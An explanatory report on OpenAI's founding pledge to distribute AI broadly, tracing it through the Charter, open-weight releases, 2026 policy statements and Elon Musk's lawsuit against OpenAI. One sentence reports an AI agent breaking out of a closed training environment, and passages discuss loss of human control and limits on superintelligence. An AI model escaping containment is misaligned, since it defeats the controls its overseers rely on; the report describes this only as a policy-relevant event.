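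Altman had already answered the misuse problem at the launch, when Levy asked whether OpenAI would be empowering "Dr. Evil". Altman replied that most people are good and together contain the bad ones, and that "many, many AIs" would likewise stop the occasional bad actor. He thought a single AI vastly more powerful than anything else would be worse, since nothing could counteract it if it went wrong or if Dr. Evil got hold of it. He also said that secrecy had rarely kept technology safe, though he was still not "a hundred percent certain".

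This answer is reasonable where defenders can keep up with attackers. If a model helps a criminal find a flaw in some software, the software's owner can use the same model to find and fix it. Bostrom's counterexample is a microbe that is cheap to engineer and prohibitively expensive to defend against. Each additional person with the technology makes it more likely that someone will release the microbe, however many good people have the technology too. Altman now accepts part of this argument. In *Our principles*, OpenAI gives AI-assisted pathogens as an example of a danger that no laboratory can deal with alone.

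Altman's reply is less convincing for AIs that nobody controls. Bostrom points out that competition among many humans did little to protect the other hominid species. AIs built from the same published code might also share the same flaw, which would make them poor guards against one another.

The reply also works only if AI is distributed evenly as well as broadly. In his March 2016 draft for Wired, Brockman wrote that many agents could keep a bad actor in check if they had "about the same capabilities".

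### From the Charter to a "personal AGI"

By 2018 OpenAI had moved closer to Bostrom's position. In the Charter it published that April, under the heading "Broadly distributed benefits", OpenAI committed to using any influence over AGI for the benefit of all and to avoiding uses that "unduly concentrate power". "Unduly" allows some concentration, as "overly" did in Musk's 2015 draft. OpenAI expected safety and security concerns to "reduce our traditional publishing", but it also expected sharing safety research to become more important. If a safety-conscious project with compatible values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI committed to stop competing with it and start helping.

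The Charter is good evidence for the defence. Ten months before OpenAI held back GPT-2, it used the Charter to tell the public that it would publish less, and warned that it would need "substantial resources". But it gave safety and security as its reasons for publishing less, and did not mention competition or revenue.

OpenAI never entirely stopped publishing models. In August 2025 it released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and sell them. People can therefore own a capable OpenAI model, and the smaller one runs on a good laptop. Two days later OpenAI launched GPT-5, its leading model at the time, and kept its parameters private.

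The defence rests much more on ChatGPT, which now gives OpenAI a very good case on breadth, at least. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* in September 2026. That is roughly one person in seven worldwide, although the total includes paying customers. Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* even discusses whether having a billion users is a disadvantage. An older OpenAI figure is less reliable. In March 2024, the company wrote that "hundreds of millions of people" used the free version every day, but ChatGPT had only 100 million weekly users in 2023, according to Tech.eu's *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman* (2025).

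Altman's 2015 draft of the pledge said that AI should not be "concentrated in the hands of the few", but the founders left those words out of the published version. He returned to the phrase in April 2026, writing in *Our principles* that OpenAI would "resist" the technology's potential to "consolidate power in the hands of the few". The new sentence is firmer in one way, because it is a promise about OpenAI's own conduct rather than a belief about AI. But a company can resist something weakly or unsuccessfully, whereas the draft opposed such concentration outright.

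Altman also wrote that key decisions about AI should go through "democratic processes" and not be left to AI laboratories alone, a point that was in neither his draft nor the pledge. He did not name the decisions or the processes. Elsewhere in the document, he acknowledged that OpenAI might have to trade "some empowerment for more resilience", which restores something like the "safely" of the launch wording. He called OpenAI's old worry about releasing GPT-2's weights "misplaced", but said the company had learned from it to release AI in stages.

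The Decoder noted that Altman offered people access to AGI without proposing a range of competing providers, so OpenAI could remain at the centre while presenting itself as a force for decentralisation. Heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) points out that OpenAI is itself one of the most powerful companies in the industry, and suggests that the vow may be a reaction to political pressure. The suggestion about political pressure is speculation about motive, while The Decoder's point is about what Altman promised.

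Two months later Altman and Pachocki partly met it. They described a good future as one in which many people, companies and countries can "build, benefit, and hold power", and set OpenAI the goal of giving "everyone on Earth a personal AGI". They also wanted to distribute AI's benefits "as widely as possible". That wording is close to the clause OpenAI had dropped from its tax return about seven months earlier, though it still lacks "evenly". They were more careful about money, writing that everyone should have "an opportunity for a meaningful share" of the prosperity.

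The first goal on their list, ahead of the personal AGI, is an automated AI researcher. Altman and Pachocki think AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028. If OpenAI has a system that can build better AI while the public has a personal assistant, AI will be distributed very broadly but very unevenly.

Altman kept returning to the subject. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026) reports an August interview in which he worried that a handful of companies or people could control AI. Kanchwala's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity* describes him warning against concentrated power and the loss of human control. A remedy for one of these dangers can make the other worse, as OpenAI's next proposal illustrates.

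In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, dated 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman wrote that AI should "maximize human empowerment", which echoes the 2015 line about human wills. They also called for limits on how much more capable than people superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) becomes. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) explains that developers would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew.

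OpenAI wants all the leading laboratories to share these rules so that cautious ones don't fall behind. After an AI agent broke out of a closed training environment in September, OpenAI paused work on its strongest models, which it said came "at a real competitive cost". Bostrom had predicted this difficulty with pausing. But Constantin notes that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules. Five developers could probably agree on such limits more easily than five hundred, which is a problem for OpenAI because it also wants many people to build AI and hold power.

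### What a free account provides

A teacher with a free ChatGPT account has access to AI, which she can use to plan lessons or check a contract. She does not possess the model, so OpenAI can change it, ration it or close her account. She could download gpt-oss-20b and keep it for good, but it is weaker than OpenAI's best models. Her account gives her no share in the company's profits, though a grant from the OpenAI Foundation might one day help her school.

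She also has no say in the rules. OpenAI's directors, whom the Foundation appoints, decide what the model may refuse to do and who gets the stronger versions. Not For Private Gain (2026) argues that after the restructuring, the nonprofit kept total control only over safety and security decisions. If so, even the Foundation lacks full authority over some of the choices that affect her.

OpenAI can fairly say that AI has reached this teacher and that she can use it for her own purposes. Its critics can reply that she is borrowing AI from a company that could take it back, and has no part in owning or governing it. The two sides disagree about whether this kind of access counts as distributing AI to her. The safety objection supports OpenAI on withholding weights, because nobody can recall a dangerous model once people have downloaded them. It has much less bearing on whether she should get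 a share of the profits or a say in the rules.

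## What Musk's lawsuit made of the founding statements

Courts do not usually enforce a statement of purpose on an organisation's website, but the statement can still be evidence in a lawsuit. It may be evidence of a contract if someone gave money in return for a promise, or of fraud if its writers never meant it. If a charity used it to raise money, it may help to show what the money was for. Musk's lawyers made all three arguments against OpenAI.

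It was unclear at first whether Musk could sue. The law professor Dana Brakman Reiser told Fortune (2024) that generally only other directors or an attorney general can bring that kind of case. She worried about profit-seekers capturing nonprofits but was "less sure" that Musk was the person to raise the issue.

### From a "Founding Agreement" to a charitable trust

Musk first sued on 29 February 2024, in a California state court. The *Complaint* (2024) alleged that he, Altman and Brockman had made a "Founding Agreement" in 2015, under which OpenAI would be a nonprofit developing AGI for humanity and would be open source, "balancing only countervailing safety considerations". It included no signed contract with these terms. To support the contract claim, it quoted OpenAI's certificate of incorporation and Altman's plan of June 2015, which Musk had accepted.

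Musk's lawyers dated the breach to 2023, when OpenAI kept GPT-4's design secret, charged for access and gave Microsoft a licence. They also wanted a judge to rule that GPT-4 was AGI, because Microsoft's licence did not cover AGI. That request was ambitious, because their best evidence was a paper in which Microsoft's own researchers had called GPT-4 an "early (yet still incomplete)" version of AGI.

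Musk's lawyers also argued more broadly that if OpenAI's conduct was lawful, start-ups would begin as charities, develop their technology with tax-deductible gifts that cost donors about 50 cents on the dollar, and then move it into a business. That is a reasonable worry about public subsidy, but the lawyers overstated it by claiming that donors would share in the profits like ordinary investors, since Musk's own donations bought him no shares.

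Musk withdrew the state suit in June 2024 without giving a reason. On 5 August he filed a much larger one in federal court, *Musk v. Altman* (4:24-cv-04722). The new *Complaint* (2024), by the lawyers Marc Toberoff and Jaymie Parkkinen, made 15 claims and argued that Altman and Brockman had deceived Musk from the start. In December 2024 OpenAI objected that Musk was reframing his claims for the fourth time in less than a year. By the time of the *Second Amended Complaint* (2025), the suit had 21 claims, Musk's company xAI had joined as a plaintiff, and Microsoft was a defendant.

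Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the claim for breach of an express contract and did not let Musk amend it. The claim stayed in the 2025 document only because removing it would have meant rewriting much of the rest. By the trial in 2026, only the claims for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment remained.

| Claim | What Musk had to prove | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | The founders agreed definite terms with him, he kept his side and they broke theirs | No signed agreement |
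| Fraud | They made promises they did not intend to keep, and he relied on them and lost by it | Showing what they intended years earlier |
| Breach of charitable trust | He gave money for a specific charitable purpose, and OpenAI used it for something else | Showing that the purpose was specific |
| Unjust enrichment | The defendants gained at his expense, and it would be unjust to let them keep the gains | Tracing their gains to his gifts |

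Musk's evidence fit the charitable trust claim better than the contract claim, because he did not have to show that anyone had made a bargain with him. But a donor who gives to a charity's general work has little say over how it does that work, so Musk still needed texts that tied his money to something specific, such as OpenAI staying a nonprofit or publishing its technology.

### Where the lawyers quoted the pledge

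The pledge played a small part in the written case. In the state *Complaint*, Musk's lawyers quoted the opening lines of the 2015 post, about benefiting humanity without financial obligations, and stopped before the pledge. They attached the whole post as an exhibit. The copy has the current wording, without "safely".

Toberoff and Parkkinen did quote the pledge twice in the federal *Complaint*, both times in a claim under racketeering law, which allows people to sue over a pattern of crimes committed through an organisation. The alleged crime was wire fraud, or fraud by means such as email and websites, so the lawyers needed to identify particular false statements. They included the pledge in a list of eight communications, mostly emails to Musk, and in another list of seven statements from OpenAI's website.

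Neither quotation is quite right. The lawyers wrote that the website had carried the sentence "From December 11, 2015 to today", but they quoted the current wording. The launch wording included the word "safely", which would have helped OpenAI.

In the other list, the lawyers wrote that Altman had emailed Musk the line about broad and even distribution on 8 December. Altman's revision of 10:34 that morning does not contain the line. He may have sent a later draft containing it that day, which would help settle who wrote the ending. But the quotation matches today's website, so the lawyers may have copied it from there.

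The pledge would have been weak evidence of fraud even if Musk's lawyers had quoted it perfectly. It begins "We believe", so Musk would have had to show that the founders did not believe it. He had also helped to draft that part of the post, which made it hard to claim that it had deceived him.

The *Second Amended Complaint*, by Toberoff and Parkkinen, retells the story of OpenAI's founding with a similar statement in place of the pledge. When OpenAI applied for charitable status in California, it said it wanted AI's benefits to be "as widely and evenly distributed as possible". This promise, which also appears in OpenAI's early tax returns, is weaker because it covers only benefits. But in a case about a charity, it is better evidence than a blog post, because OpenAI made it to a regulator to obtain a legal status.

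### The certificate and the drafts sent to Musk

Musk's lawyers relied much more on the certificate of incorporation. OpenAI filed it in Delaware on 8 December 2015, the same day Musk and Altman were exchanging drafts of the post. In the certificate, OpenAI stated that its specific purpose was to fund "research, development and distribution of technology related to artificial intelligence" and that it "will seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". It also declared its property "irrevocably dedicated" to its purposes.

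The certificate is in some ways a stronger commitment than the pledge. It is a legal document about OpenAI's own purpose, and it refers to distributing technology, an idea the founders had cut from the opening of the post before publishing it. But the open-source clause only requires OpenAI to "seek to" publish, and only "when applicable", which the certificate does not define.

OpenAI argued in its counterclaims of April 2025 that this flexibility was deliberate. It pointed out that Musk and Altman had decided in June 2015 to keep discussing which work OpenAI should open-source. It also cited the 2016 email in which Sutskever proposed becoming less open. If the founders planned to decide case by case, it is hard to argue that they had promised Musk open source as a fixed term. The June email is particularly awkward for him because his lawyers had used Altman's plan from the same month as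 proof of the Founding Agreement.

A draft that Musk received on 14 March 2017 is better evidence for his side. The federal *Complaint* describes it as an online post promising that OpenAI would share its research and techniques "unless there is evidence that doing so would harm humanity". The draft favored openness partly to keep AI from "primarily benefiting whoever controls the technology". The promise makes sharing the default and requires evidence of harm for any exception. OpenAI could not easily reconcile it with keeping GPT-4's design secret partly because of competition.

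But the draft came too late to explain most of Musk's donations. He had already given about $33.6 million of an eventual $44.6 million, according to his lawyers' own table of payments. Altman sent him a draft of the Charter later still, in April 2018, and OpenAI warned investors in 2019 that they should view their money "in the spirit of a donation".

### The 2017 dispute over control

By the time of the trial, Musk said he had donated about $38 million and had given it for a specific nonprofit mission. The higher figure in the complaints covers 53 transfers between May 2016 and September 2020. The transfers through the end of 2018 total $38.5 million, which may be where the lower figure comes from.

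OpenAI answered that nobody had made Musk a binding promise of that kind and that the nonprofit still governs the business. It also argued that he had wanted a for-profit himself, as long as he ran it.

In the summer of 2017 the founders were coming to think that computing would cost billions of dollars. Brockman wrote after a meeting on 13 July that Musk thought a nonprofit had been right early on but "may not be the right one now". On 11 August an OpenAI system beat one of the world's best players at a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2. That night Musk told his colleagues that the win was "the triggering event" for OpenAI's next step.

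They then negotiated over a for-profit company. OpenAI says that Musk demanded a majority of the shares, a majority of the board and the job of chief executive, explaining that he needed $80 billion for a colony on Mars. He said he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company". On 15 September his wealth manager registered a public benefit corporation called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc.

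Within two years of setting out to keep AI away from a single owner, OpenAI's founders were arguing about whether one of them was trying to become that owner. Sutskever wrote in an email to Musk that OpenAI existed partly to avoid an "AGI dictatorship" and should not create "a structure where you could become a dictator". His objection is much closer to the fear behind the pledge than most of what the two sides later argued about in court.

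On 20 September Musk told the others to "go do something on your own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit". He said he would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay. Altman replied the next day that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!"

Musk's lawyers treated this exchange as a promise made to a donor who had just threatened to stop paying. It is probably the best evidence they had, since the condition and the assurance are both in writing. But their complaints described Altman and Brockman as pressing for a for-profit, and said only that Musk had "briefly toyed" with using Tesla to fund OpenAI. Their account left out his demand for control and the company he had registered. Musk proposed folding OpenAI into Tesla in late 2017 and again in early 2018, after he had supposedly insisted on a nonprofit.

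Musk's later payments are also hard to fit with his account. OpenAI announced its capped-profit company on 11 March 2019. According to OpenAI, Musk had known about it in advance and had turned down shares. He then made 19 more monthly payments of $290,000, about $5.5 million in total. He must have known by then that OpenAI had a for-profit arm, though he might have believed that the nonprofit was still in charge, as OpenAI was telling everyone. He made the last payment on 14 September 2020, eight days before OpenAI announced that it had licensed GPT-3 exclusively to Microsoft.

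### The trial and the time limit

The trial in Oakland lasted about three weeks in April and May 2026. Nine jurors served as an advisory jury. Musk wanted the court to take back the defendants' gains, and judges normally decide such claims themselves. On 18 May, after deliberating for less than two hours, the jurors found that he had brought his claims too late, and Gonzalez Rogers adopted their verdict.

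The law sets time limits on lawsuits because memories fade and people need to know when a dispute is over. The period generally starts when the plaintiff knows about the alleged wrong, or has enough information that he should have found out. Musk filed the federal suit more than five years after OpenAI announced its for-profit arm and almost four years after the Microsoft licence.

The *Second Amended Complaint* argued that Altman and Brockman had hidden what they were doing, so that Musk could not have discovered it even with due diligence. That was hard to defend when OpenAI had announced the events on its website. The state *Complaint* had accepted that OpenAI set up its first for-profit company to fund the nonprofit's mission, and had dated the breach to 2023, only a year before Musk sued. In the federal case, his lawyers called the for-profit companies the foundation of a scheme that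 went back to 2015. This change of legal theory may have made concealment even harder to argue, because a longer alleged scheme gave Musk more time to notice it.

The jury found that Musk sued too late, which doesn't settle whether his claims were true. Jurors could have reached the same verdict whether they thought OpenAI had betrayed its mission in 2019 or had done nothing wrong. The verdict therefore doesn't prove that OpenAI kept its founding promises or that Musk would have won on the substance. Even if appeal judges disagreed about the timing, they would most likely send the case back for someone else to decide the rest.

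The verdict also leaves others free to raise the question. The attorneys general of California and Delaware were not parties to the case and have their own powers over charities.

Gonzalez Rogers had divided the case into phases, and the trial did not decide the antitrust claims, in which Musk and xAI accuse OpenAI and Microsoft of trying to shut out competitors, partly by getting investors to promise not to fund them. These claims do not depend on what anyone promised in 2015, but they are relevant to how widely AI is distributed, because if investors could back only one leading developer, fewer companies could build the most capable systems.
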